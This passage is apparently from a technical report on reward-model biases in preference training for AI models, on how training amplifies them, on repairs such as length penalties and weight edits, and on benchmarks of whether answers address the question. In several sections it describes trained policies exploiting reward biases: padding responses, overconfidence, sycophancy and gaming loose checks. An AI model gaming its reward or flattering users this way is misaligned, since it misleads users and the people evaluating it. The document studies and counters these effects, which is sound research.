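The size of the gap between the two scores also matters. Suppose the right answer to the Keep question scores 2.0 and the irrelevant command scores 1.5. The grader passes, but the 0.64-point bonus for structure estimated earlier from the Skywork sample would raise the irrelevant reply to 2.14, above the right answer. Scoring a second irrelevant reply with headings and a list would show whether this happens.

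An irrelevant reply doesn't always have to score below a wrong answer, because a wrong answer can do more harm. If someone asks how to keep their changes and gets a command for resizing an image, they will probably notice and ask again. If they get `git reset --hard HEAD~1` instead, they may run it and lose the work they wanted to keep.

Passing this control shows only that a grader can reject an obviously unrelated response. The two git questions differ in a few words, so a grader could recognise that an image command is out of place and still not distinguish "keep" from "discard". The grader therefore needs the reversal test too.

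### When a question-independent preference is legitimate

A large independent part may be reasonable, because clear sentences are better than garbled ones for almost any question. If Response B were full of typing errors, a good grader might give it a lower score on both questions, and the tester could mistake this for a failure to read the second question. Both responses in a reversal pair should therefore be equally well written, and each should answer its own question well but not the other. A response that listed `--soft` and `--hard` and explained the difference might deserve the higher score on both questions.

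Harmful requests can produce the same false alarm, because a refusal may be right for both of two neighbouring requests, in which case the preference should not reverse. Lu and colleagues ran into this problem with their decoder, which could treat a safe refusal as off-topic and a dangerous answer as relevant, so they switched off their adjustment for any pair in which the preferred response looked much less relevant than the rejected one.

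The git pair has a milder version of this problem. The `--hard` option also erases uncommitted edits to files that git already tracks, so a grader that favours safer commands may prefer `--soft` whatever the question. To check whether this explains the independent part of 1.0, a tester could add pairs in which neither command can do damage. For example, `git branch --merged` lists branches that have been merged into the current one, and `git branch --no-merged` lists those that have not. If the independent part almost disappears on such pairs, a preference for safer commands is a likely explanation.

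Response A is still wrong on the Discard question, however cautious it is, because the user asked to remove the changes and A keeps them. The tester could add a third response that gives the `--hard` command and warns that it also erases uncommitted edits. A grader that favours caution for good reason should score this response above A on the Discard question. If it still scores A higher, it is giving caution more weight than the user's request.

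## Training on the reward and repairing it

A slight preference in a reward model can become a strong habit in an assistant trained on it. With the 0.64-point bonus for structure estimated earlier from the Skywork sample, a structured response would win about two comparisons in three. A policy trained on the same bonus could use structure in nearly every response.

### How training enlarges a small bonus

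The penalty that keeps a policy close to the model it started as, called the reference model, usually relies on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A coefficient β sets its strength. The policy with the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is:

trained probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the probability that the reference model gave each response y to the prompt x by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty and makes the factor grow faster.

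Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses to a question are structured, and the structured and plain responses would score equally well without the bonus. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a structured response by e^6.4, or about 600. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 150, and the share of structured responses rises from 20% to about 99%. The same calculation for other values of β, and for the 0.18-point bonus for jargon, gives:

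| β | Share after training, 0.64 bonus | Share after training, 0.18 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 60% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two smaller values of β both appear in experiments described below.

Training can also strengthen a preference for a wrong answer. In the earlier example, Response B scored 0.14 points above Response A because its headings outweighed A's correct git command. That gap corresponds to a predicted 53% chance that a person would choose B. If the reference model produced only these two responses, equally often, the policy trained with β = 0.1 would give B 80% of the time.

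Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. If structured responses always score higher than plain ones, the kept response is plain only when all n are plain. If each of eight responses has a 20% chance of being structured, all eight are plain about 17% of the time (0.8^8), so about 83% of the kept responses are structured.

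These calculations assume that nothing else about the responses affects which one wins. Real responses also differ in content, and training usually stops before the optimum, so the changes are often smaller than calculated.

### What happens in real training runs

Length is the best-known case. Singhal and others found in *A Long Way to Go* (2024) that labellers chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, as Wang and colleagues report in *Patterning in Practice*. Reward models trained on such data gave scores that correlated strongly with length.

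Zhang and colleagues measured how selection and training affect formatting, using the reward models from their data-injection experiment. They first tried best-of-n sampling with Llama 3 8B. With the reward model they had biased towards bold text and lists, increasing n from 1 to 256 raised the share of selected responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained on data without any formatted responses.

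These increases are far smaller than the simple calculation would predict. If lists always won and each response had a separate 57% chance of containing one, at least one of 256 responses would almost certainly contain a list, and a response with a list would win. Differences in content probably outweighed the format bonus in many cases. The policy may also have used lists in nearly all its responses to some prompts and none to others, which would leave the reward model with little or no choice of format.

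Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. For each prompt, a reward model scored five of the policy's own responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair. Llama 3 8B already used bold text and lists often, and training with any of the four reward models made it use both more.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy in rounds, splitting the prompts into three sets and using the updated policy to generate new responses for each set. After the first round, the policy was about as biased as one trained on all the prompts in a single pass, and the later rounds increased the bias further. The latest policy also became the new reference model after each round, so the KL penalty no longer tied the policy to the original model. If every round reached the optimum, a fixed bonus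 would have the same effect over three rounds at β = 0.1 as in one round at β = 0.033.

Two papers from 2026 report similar growth in length. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida used two small reward models to label data for DPO. Llama 3 8B's responses became 11% longer with one and 20% longer with the other. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its average response grew from 274 to 331 words, while the quality rating given by Claude Sonnet 5 rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

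In Shinoda and colleagues' experiment, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, statistically adjusted for length, also rose from 26% to about 38% with both reward models. Training improved the responses but also lengthened them, so it is difficult to remove the extra length without losing some of the improvement.

### Penalising length

The simplest repair subtracts points for each character or token. A more flexible one, which Huang and others proposed, fits a curve that predicts a response's score from its length, then subtracts the prediction. Shinoda and colleagues tested both on a reward model called FsfairX, with RM-Bench, the benchmark in which the right answer has the more elaborate style on the easy split and the plainer style on the hard split:

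| Version of FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 38.6 points |
| With length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 22.8 points |
| With length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −20.4 points |

Some of the original model's accuracy on the easy split came from its preference for elaborate responses, so a successful repair should lower that accuracy towards the normal figure. By that standard, the length penalty was an improvement, but the regression went too far and left the model favouring plain responses. Shinoda and colleagues instead count the loss of accuracy on the easy split as a drawback of these methods.

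When Shinoda and colleagues applied the penalty to the other reward model, GRM, and used its choices to train Llama 3 8B with DPO, the responses became 20% shorter than before training. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the penalty raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for both win rates and may favour longer responses, so it is unclear whether the shorter responses were worse.

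A length correction can also reduce length bias across a dataset but fail to remove it among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested the regression method on five reward models with best-of-n sampling, which only compares responses to the same prompt. Across all AlpacaEval responses, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four state-of-the-art reward models all ended up favouring shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, the correction left all five models favouring longer solutions, and the accuracy of the solutions selected by one model fell by 3.6 points.

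### Changing the training data

Developers can change what the reward model learns instead of correcting its scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They then fine-tuned reward models on pairs that ranked the original chosen response above the rewritten one, along with some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

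Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy.

The way the pairs were built helps explain the increase for structure. The response with the added feature loses every new pair, so training keeps lowering the feature's weight even if it is already low enough. This is the data-injection experiment in reverse. The method suits jargon, which people mostly disliked, but not structure, which they usually preferred. Letting human votes decide the winner of each new pair would be safer for a feature that people sometimes want.

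Patterning, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper, keeps the existing pairs and changes how much each one counts. It has three steps:

1. Train a reward model, then estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's losses on the three RM-Bench splits.
2. Calculate a set of weights that should improve results on the hard split and worsen them on the easy split.
3. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

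With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, accuracy on the hard split rose by 14.2 points, to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy split fell by 14.0 points, to 73.6%. Accuracy on the normal split fell by 1.5 points. The new model therefore relied less on style but was no better at picking the correct answer when both answers had the same style. Accuracy also fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent test because the weights came from results on RM-Bench.

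Patterning makes side effects easier to investigate because each weight belongs to a particular pair. When accuracy collapsed on a set of safety prompts that the assistant should answer, Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by experiment. They then set separate targets for each subject area. This second version gained less on the hard split (10.2 points) and lost more on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points), but its overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points. The original weights also worked for the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B, so developers may not need to recalculate them for every model.

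### Editing a trained reward model

The small layer that outputs a reward model's score usually applies a linear formula:

r = w · h + b

Here h is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If a direction p in the space of h corresponds to length, a developer can remove the component of h along p before calculating the score.

Fein and colleagues found such a direction, p, by averaging h over long correct solutions and over short ones, then taking the difference. They scaled p to length 1 and replaced h with h − (p · h)p. They measured accuracy on school mathematics as how often a reward model chose a correct solution over a wrong one. The change narrowed the gap in accuracy between long and short correct solutions, without lowering accuracy on the short ones. It worked both for the old model that favoured length and for newer ones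 that penalised it.

The method also worked for stated uncertainty. Before the repair, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterwards, the models still preferred the direct version of an answer when they could tell correct from incorrect answers to that question, but preferred the hesitant version when they couldn't. Sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models were harder to remove. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the fact that these biases don't lie along a single direction.

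Shinoda and colleagues find neurons whose activity rises or falls with features such as length, bold text or exclamation marks, then hold those neurons at their median values when the model scores a response. The method changes fewer than 2% of the neurons, and they report that it avoids the trade-offs of length correction. With FsfairX, however, it avoided them mainly because it had little effect. The gap between easy and hard accuracy was 38.6 points before the intervention and 39.9 after.

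Training on the edited scores usually raised both AlpacaEval win rates, but didn't make the responses much shorter. Llama 3 8B trained with the edited GRM won 50.1% of comparisons, up from 47.5% with the unedited version, and its responses were very slightly longer. The edit may have helped in some way other than reducing length bias.

BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues' method, edits the final weights:

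w′ = w − λ × (w · c / c · c) × c

Here, c is the direction along which h varies with a feature, and λ sets the strength of the edit. With λ = 1 and c = p, the edit gives the same scores as Fein and colleagues' projection. BiasReducer differs mainly in how it chooses the direction, the strength and the features to edit. It learns to detect each feature from natural differences between responses and from controlled rewrites. It then picks the strength that changes the scores most while keeping any loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a set limit. For a new dataset, it uses the responses and scores to choose which edits to apply, and doesn't require data on which response people preferred.

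The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard split, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. In all three tests, the better response tends to have less of the feature, so a reward model that just penalised formatting or length would also do well. Results on RM-Bench's easy split would help rule this out.

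Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies with GRPO, using an original and an edited version of the same reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses:

| Policy | Reward used in training | Average words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
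| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

The edited reward prevented most of the growth in length without reducing rated quality. This result is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it comes from responses that the trained policies generated. But the ratings depend on a single judge, and they don't cover expressed confidence.

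### Replacing the learned score

Developers can avoid a learned preference for headings by using a program check as the reward. The script for the git question, for example, could give 1 point if the recommended command works and 0 if it doesn't. The formula for the trained policy then multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the check doesn't remove an existing habit of using headings. If 20% of the reference model's correct answers have headings, 20% of the trained policy's correct answers will too.

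A poorly designed check can still reward unnecessary text. If the check accepts any response in which at least one command works, the policy can raise its reward by listing ten commands, and the user has to work out which one to run.

Rubrics give developers more control over open-ended answers, but a criterion can restore the preference they wanted to remove. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for the right command, 1 for an explanation and 1 for clear structure, and the developer divides the total by 5. Response A, the correct one-line answer, scores 0.6. Response B scores 0.4 at most, so the rubric ranks them correctly. But a response with the right command, an explanation and headings scores 1.0. At β = 0.1, training would multiply its odds against Response A by e^4, or about 55, although the user asked only for a command. The developer could award the last two points only when the question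 calls for an explanation or structure, but the judge would then have to recognise those questions.

### When a repair moves the bias

A penalty on one feature can change others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they demonstrated it with a length penalty:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × n / 100

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 8, ten extra tokens add 0.8 points to the penalty.

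They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They set β to 0.02, ran 600 training steps, and repeated the training four times for each of three penalties (λ = 0, 4 and 8). The average results at the two extremes were:

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
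| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the probability that the policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at about their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the changes in both.

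Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so the need to be brief and the reward for confidence both push a policy to drop its hedges. But brevity could also have reduced accuracy directly, for instance by leaving less room to recall related facts before answering. Accuracy fell by 15 points, much more than confidence rose, and the loss of hedges alone wouldn't explain that fall.

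The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a leading assistant. Besides its possible effect on confidence, a length penalty could favour sycophancy. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy in their training runs.

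They classify repairs by what happens to the trained policy's true quality and to the surface features that the repair didn't target:

| True quality | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

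The length penalty was a harmful substitution. The results of other repairs depend on the data used to estimate the bias, which were human votes in one case and an LLM judge's choices in another.

The right-hand column counts a change in either direction, so a length repair that also reduced overconfidence would be classed as a contaminated success, although most developers would welcome it. Researchers should therefore report which way each feature moved, as well as the category.

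Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on repairing preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported that the trained or selected responses improved, but not whether the other relevant surface features had changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the true quality of the policy's responses. None of the 30 provided enough evidence to establish a successful repair, and none measured the policy's confidence. This doesn't mean that the repairs failed. Fein and colleagues' projection, for example, still improved the selected responses for four of five reward models when Lamparth and colleagues retested it. (Fein and Lamparth are authors of both papers.)

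### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a repair

The effect of a repair depends on which features occur together in the policy's responses, and a fixed test set may contain different combinations. Lamparth and colleagues proved that even a test set labelled with the true quality of every response can give identical results for a repair that succeeds and one that fails.

A simplified version of the proof uses three features: length, confidence and correctness. The original reward model gives 1 point for each unit of each feature, and the repair removes the points for length. True quality depends only on correctness. In the test set the three features are unrelated, so the repair appears to remove the length bias without affecting anything else.

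Now train a policy on each reward. If the features in the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with the same spread, the repair changes the policy's averages by:

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in correctness = −(correlation of length with correctness) / β

When the reward model stops paying for length, the policy also loses whatever used to come with it. With β = 1, four different reference models give four different outcomes:

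| Length and confidence | Length and correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The first two columns are correlations in the reference model's responses. The test set, the reward model and the repair are the same in every row, so no test-set score can distinguish the rows. In the third row, longer responses are less confident and more often correct. This matches the GRPO experiment, where the penalty made the policy more confident and less accurate.

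Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of a reward model's scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the earlier example, with β = 1, doubling the scores would raise the share of structured responses from 32% to 47%. Repairs often change the scale, so developers should report it before and after.

The one partial exception is when the test responses come from the reference model. A developer can then estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each response by exp(r / β). But at β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few high-scoring responses would determine the estimate and make it unreliable.

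Published results also show that a reward model's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with it will perform. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and others in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy. Shinoda and colleagues found that a 70B reward model did best on both of their benchmarks, but policies trained on its choices often did worse on AlpacaEval than those trained with much smaller, corrected reward models.

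### Checking the trained policy's responses

A developer therefore needs to examine responses that the policy produces under both the original and the repaired reward. A short training run or best-of-n sampling is enough to begin with. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference models from different families, because a repair that works with one can fail with another, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. For the preferences studied here, the developer should also measure structure, jargon and each kind of self-analysis.

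Measuring correctness requires a test that doesn't share the reward model's biases. If an LLM judge that favours confident answers assessed the length penalty, it might report an improvement in quality even if the answers were no more correct. Factual questions with known answers avoid this problem, but the policy should write its answers rather than choose from a list, because the damage measured on TriviaQA did not show up on MMLU, which is multiple choice.

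Measuring more features also produces more false alarms. With five independent features and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. A developer could repeat the training with new random seeds to see whether the change appears again. Even if none of the measured features changes, the policy may have changed in a way that nobody measured.

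## Measuring whether a response answers the question asked

A response answers a question if the user no longer needs to ask it once they believe the response. For example, if a user asks which git command undoes the last commit but keeps the changes, the response has to name a command. Even a wrong command would answer the question, but a response made up entirely of true statements wouldn't if it named no command.

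Answering is therefore different from being true, on topic or complete:

| Response | Assessment |
|---|---|
| `git reset --soft HEAD~1` | answers the question, and is true |
| `git revert HEAD` | answers the question, but is false |
| "Git can undo a commit without losing your changes." | true and on topic, but doesn't answer the question |
| "You need one of the forms of `git reset`." | true, but incomplete, because the user still has to find out which form |

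A complete answer doesn't have to cover everything about `git reset`, only what the user asked. An evaluation should record answering and truth separately, because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. (The question-reversal test didn't need this distinction, so there "answers" meant "answers correctly".)

The wording of a question doesn't always show what the user wants to know. If the user writes "Is there a command that undoes the last commit but keeps the changes?", the reply "Yes" is literally a true answer, but the user almost certainly wants the command. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation normally follow certain maxims, including quantity (give as much information as the exchange requires and no more) and relation (be relevant). Replying "Yes" breaks the maxim of quantity by giving too little information, and replying with a history of git breaks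 the maxim of relation.

Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question that people in a conversation are trying to settle at a given moment. An evaluator should check whether each response answers that question. If the user's wording leaves the question unclear, the evaluator should write it down before reading any responses.

### Questions with a false presupposition

Suppose a user asks, "Which option makes `git revert` delete the last commit from the history?" No option does, because `git revert` leaves that commit in place. The right reply says so and explains that `git reset` can remove the commit. This counts as an answer, although it names no option, because a user who believed it would no longer need to ask. A test that checked only whether a reply names an option would fail this reply and pass one that invented an option.

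*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests by the company Giskard, includes questions of this kind taken from satirical websites. Its scoring instructions give the example "What was the name of the first canine president of the US?" A response fails if it names a dog and passes if it denies the event or says it does not know of it.

These rules are too lenient to measure whether a response answers the question. If a satirical article gave a false answer to a serious question, any response that doesn't repeat that answer passes, even if it is wrong in another way. In a related test on misconceptions and pseudoscience, a refusal counts as correct. A high score therefore shows that a model avoids spreading particular falsehoods, not that it answers questions. An evaluator who wants to measure answering should give more credit for "No dog has ever been president"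 than for "I'm not aware of that", because only the first corrects the user's belief.

### Excess over a minimal sufficient answer

Once a response has answered the question, any further text may be unnecessary. An evaluator can measure how much is unnecessary by comparing the response with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest response that is correct, clear and enough to answer the question.

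Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built the YapBench benchmark on this comparison. It has 304 prompts in three categories, each with a minimal sufficient answer as its baseline:

| Category | Prompts | Example | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or empty input | 60 | :):):) | Could you clarify your question? |
| Short factual question | 126 | Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell |
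| One-line command or code | 118 | Count lines in file.txt using wc | `wc -l file.txt` |

The baseline must be short enough that removing any part would make it incorrect or unclear. When several short answers were correct, the researchers chose the most common one. They revised or dropped prompts when they kept disagreeing about what counted as a sufficient answer.

The score for each response is its excess length in characters:

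score = max(0, response length − baseline length)

The count ignores Markdown symbols, so a heading adds only the words it contains. It also leaves out reasoning that the system returns separately from its final answer. A model's overall score, its YapIndex, is the average of its median scores in the three categories.

On the git question, the baseline `git reset --soft HEAD~1` has 23 characters. A 900-character response that contains the right command scores 900 − 23 = 877. The wrong answer `git revert HEAD` has 15 characters, fewer than the baseline, so it gets a perfect score of 0.

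Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without reasoning. These are some of the results, where lower is better:

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear input | Facts | Commands and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
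| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in this table, had the best score, and GLM-4.5 had the worst. The overall figure does not show the large differences between categories. GPT-5 added fewer than nine characters to a typical factual answer, but more than 270 to a typical reply to unclear input, where a short request for clarification would have been enough.

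Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be slightly more verbose, but the correlation was only 0.21 and could easily be due to chance. Switching on reasoning had no consistent effect. It raised the YapIndex of Qwen-Plus from 267 to 800 but lowered that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 426 to 215.

Borisov and colleagues think the extra text is consistent with training and evaluation that favour longer answers. Their benchmark can't establish the cause because it doesn't compare the same model before and after such training. The tests also predate many newer models.

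YapBench's main weakness is that it doesn't check whether responses are correct. Borisov and colleagues argue that nearly any assistant can answer the factual and command prompts, but an assistant that returned an empty reply to every prompt would have a YapIndex of 0 and beat all 76 models.

A check for correctness should also cover anything the response adds to the answer. When asked for the smallest planet in the solar system, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury. It then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, although the same response gave diameters of 2,377 km for Pluto and 4,879 km for Mercury.

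Dividing length by accuracy is one way to combine the two. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) does this for models that process images and text. Its own models used 47 to 64 tokens per correct answer, while the most verbose comparison model used about 40 times as many. But a ratio lets brevity make up for errors. An assistant that averages 10 tokens and is right 25% of the time uses 40 tokens per correct answer, the same as one that averages 36 tokens and is right 90% of the time. Reporting accuracy first, then the excess length of the correct responses, is safer.

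Unnecessary text and wrong answers can also occur together. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that people find easy but which trigger needless reasoning in language models. Some test whether a model recognises that a question has no answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini generated up to 70 times more tokens than necessary, and often failed where GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before replying, succeeded. Because the prompts were designed to cause this problem, the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

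### When a short answer is not enough

A minimal answer can leave out a warning that the user needs. If the user wants to discard the changes, `git reset --hard HEAD~1` is correct and clear, but adding "This also erases uncommitted edits." on a new line would raise the YapBench score from 0 to 36. An evaluator should therefore include a warning in the baseline if the user could permanently lose something without it.

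Learners often need reasons as well. A student might ask the git question in the same words because they want to understand how commits work, and the command alone wouldn't help much with that. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail is useful, so that the benchmark doesn't reward extreme brevity.

Asking for short answers can also make models less accurate. Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models, none of them reasoning models, on 876 items based on satirical material. Of these, 446 included an instruction to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words", and the other 430 did not. The instruction made a significant difference for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. It had no significant effect on the other six, which included Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini.

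*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's report on the results, suggests that a model told to be brief has no room to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. That can't be the whole explanation, because "No dog has ever been president" is short and would pass. A request for a few words may also encourage the model to supply a name, since the question asks for one. A tester could test this by adding "If the question contains a mistake, point it out" to the instructions while still asking for a brief answer.

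A newer study found the opposite effect on ordinary benchmark problems. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading comprehension and common sense. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of these. Hakim then asked seven of the models for short answers to those 115 problems, with limits such as 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points, from 40.2%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

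The choice of problems probably exaggerates the benefit. Large models had got most of these problems wrong, so any new prompt could correct far more answers than it could spoil. This doesn't explain the whole benefit, since the small models, which had mostly been right, lost little under the new prompt. But a gain of 26.3 points on 115 problems adds only about 2 points over the full set, and a loss of 2.2 points on the other 1,370 would cancel it.

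The short answers also didn't help large models catch up with small ones on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test. When Hakim asked for only the final answer, both large and small models became less accurate, which suggests that some working was useful.

Brevity may therefore help when a model spoils a correct solution by elaborating, but do harm when the model needs the extra words to work out the answer or correct the question. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues used in training also did harm, making answers to factual questions less accurate. Setting a minimal sufficient answer for each question is better than imposing one word limit on all of them.

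### Matching a response to a reference answer

The simplest way to check correctness is to compare the response with a known right answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines a correct response as a member of the set of correct answers to the question. Evaluators can rarely list the whole set, because people can word the same answer in many ways.

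Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty by listing the right answer among wrong ones. But a model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose from the options alone. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where random guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing gives 10%.

Their alternative, answer matching, has three steps:

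1. Give the assistant the question without any options and let it respond freely.
2. Give a second language model, the matcher, the question, the response and a reference answer.
3. Ask the matcher whether the response means the same as the reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues compared several methods on difficult mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

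| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

Having the reference answer mattered more than model size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference answer did far better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. Matching also worked well on science and general knowledge questions with written answers, where recent models agreed with human graders about as closely as two people agree with each other.

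The method depends on the question having a specific answer, and Chandak and colleagues removed questions that didn't. When a question has more than one right answer, as the git question does, the evaluator should list them all. If a question rests on a false assumption, the reference answer should correct it. For many requests for advice, no list of reference answers could cover all the good responses.

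Like a program check, a matcher may accept a list of ten commands that includes the right one, unless the evaluator tells it to judge only the command the response finally recommends. Even then, a padded response with one right command would still pass, so evaluators must also measure excess length.

### Recovering the question from the response

An evaluator without a reference answer can work backwards, by asking a language model what question the response seems to answer. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced this method for systems that retrieve documents and use them to answer questions. Their answer-relevance measure, part of a set called RAGAS, works as follows:

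1. Give a language model the response, without the original question.
2. Ask it to generate n questions that the response could answer.
3. Convert the original question and each generated one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the original question and each generated one, and take the average.

If q is the original question and q_1 to q_n are the generated ones, then

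answer relevance = (sim(q, q_1) + … + sim(q, q_n)) / n

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and decreases as their directions diverge. If three generated questions had similarities of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.90 to the original, the response would score 0.92.

By design, the measure doesn't depend on whether the response is true, so it comes closer than answer matching to measuring only whether the response answers the question. But it could easily fail to detect that a response answers a similar but different question. For example, a user might ask which command undoes the last commit and keeps the changes, and get the response `git reset --hard HEAD~1`. From that response, a model might generate "Which command undoes the last commit and discards the changes?" This differs from the user's question in only a few words, so the embeddings would probably be very similar.

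Very short answers cause the opposite problem. "Jupiter" is enough to answer "What is the largest planet in the solar system?", but a model given only that word might generate a question about the Great Red Spot or Roman gods. "The largest planet in the solar system is Jupiter" would probably score higher because it repeats the question. The measure can therefore favour a surface feature, restating the question, over the shortest good answer.

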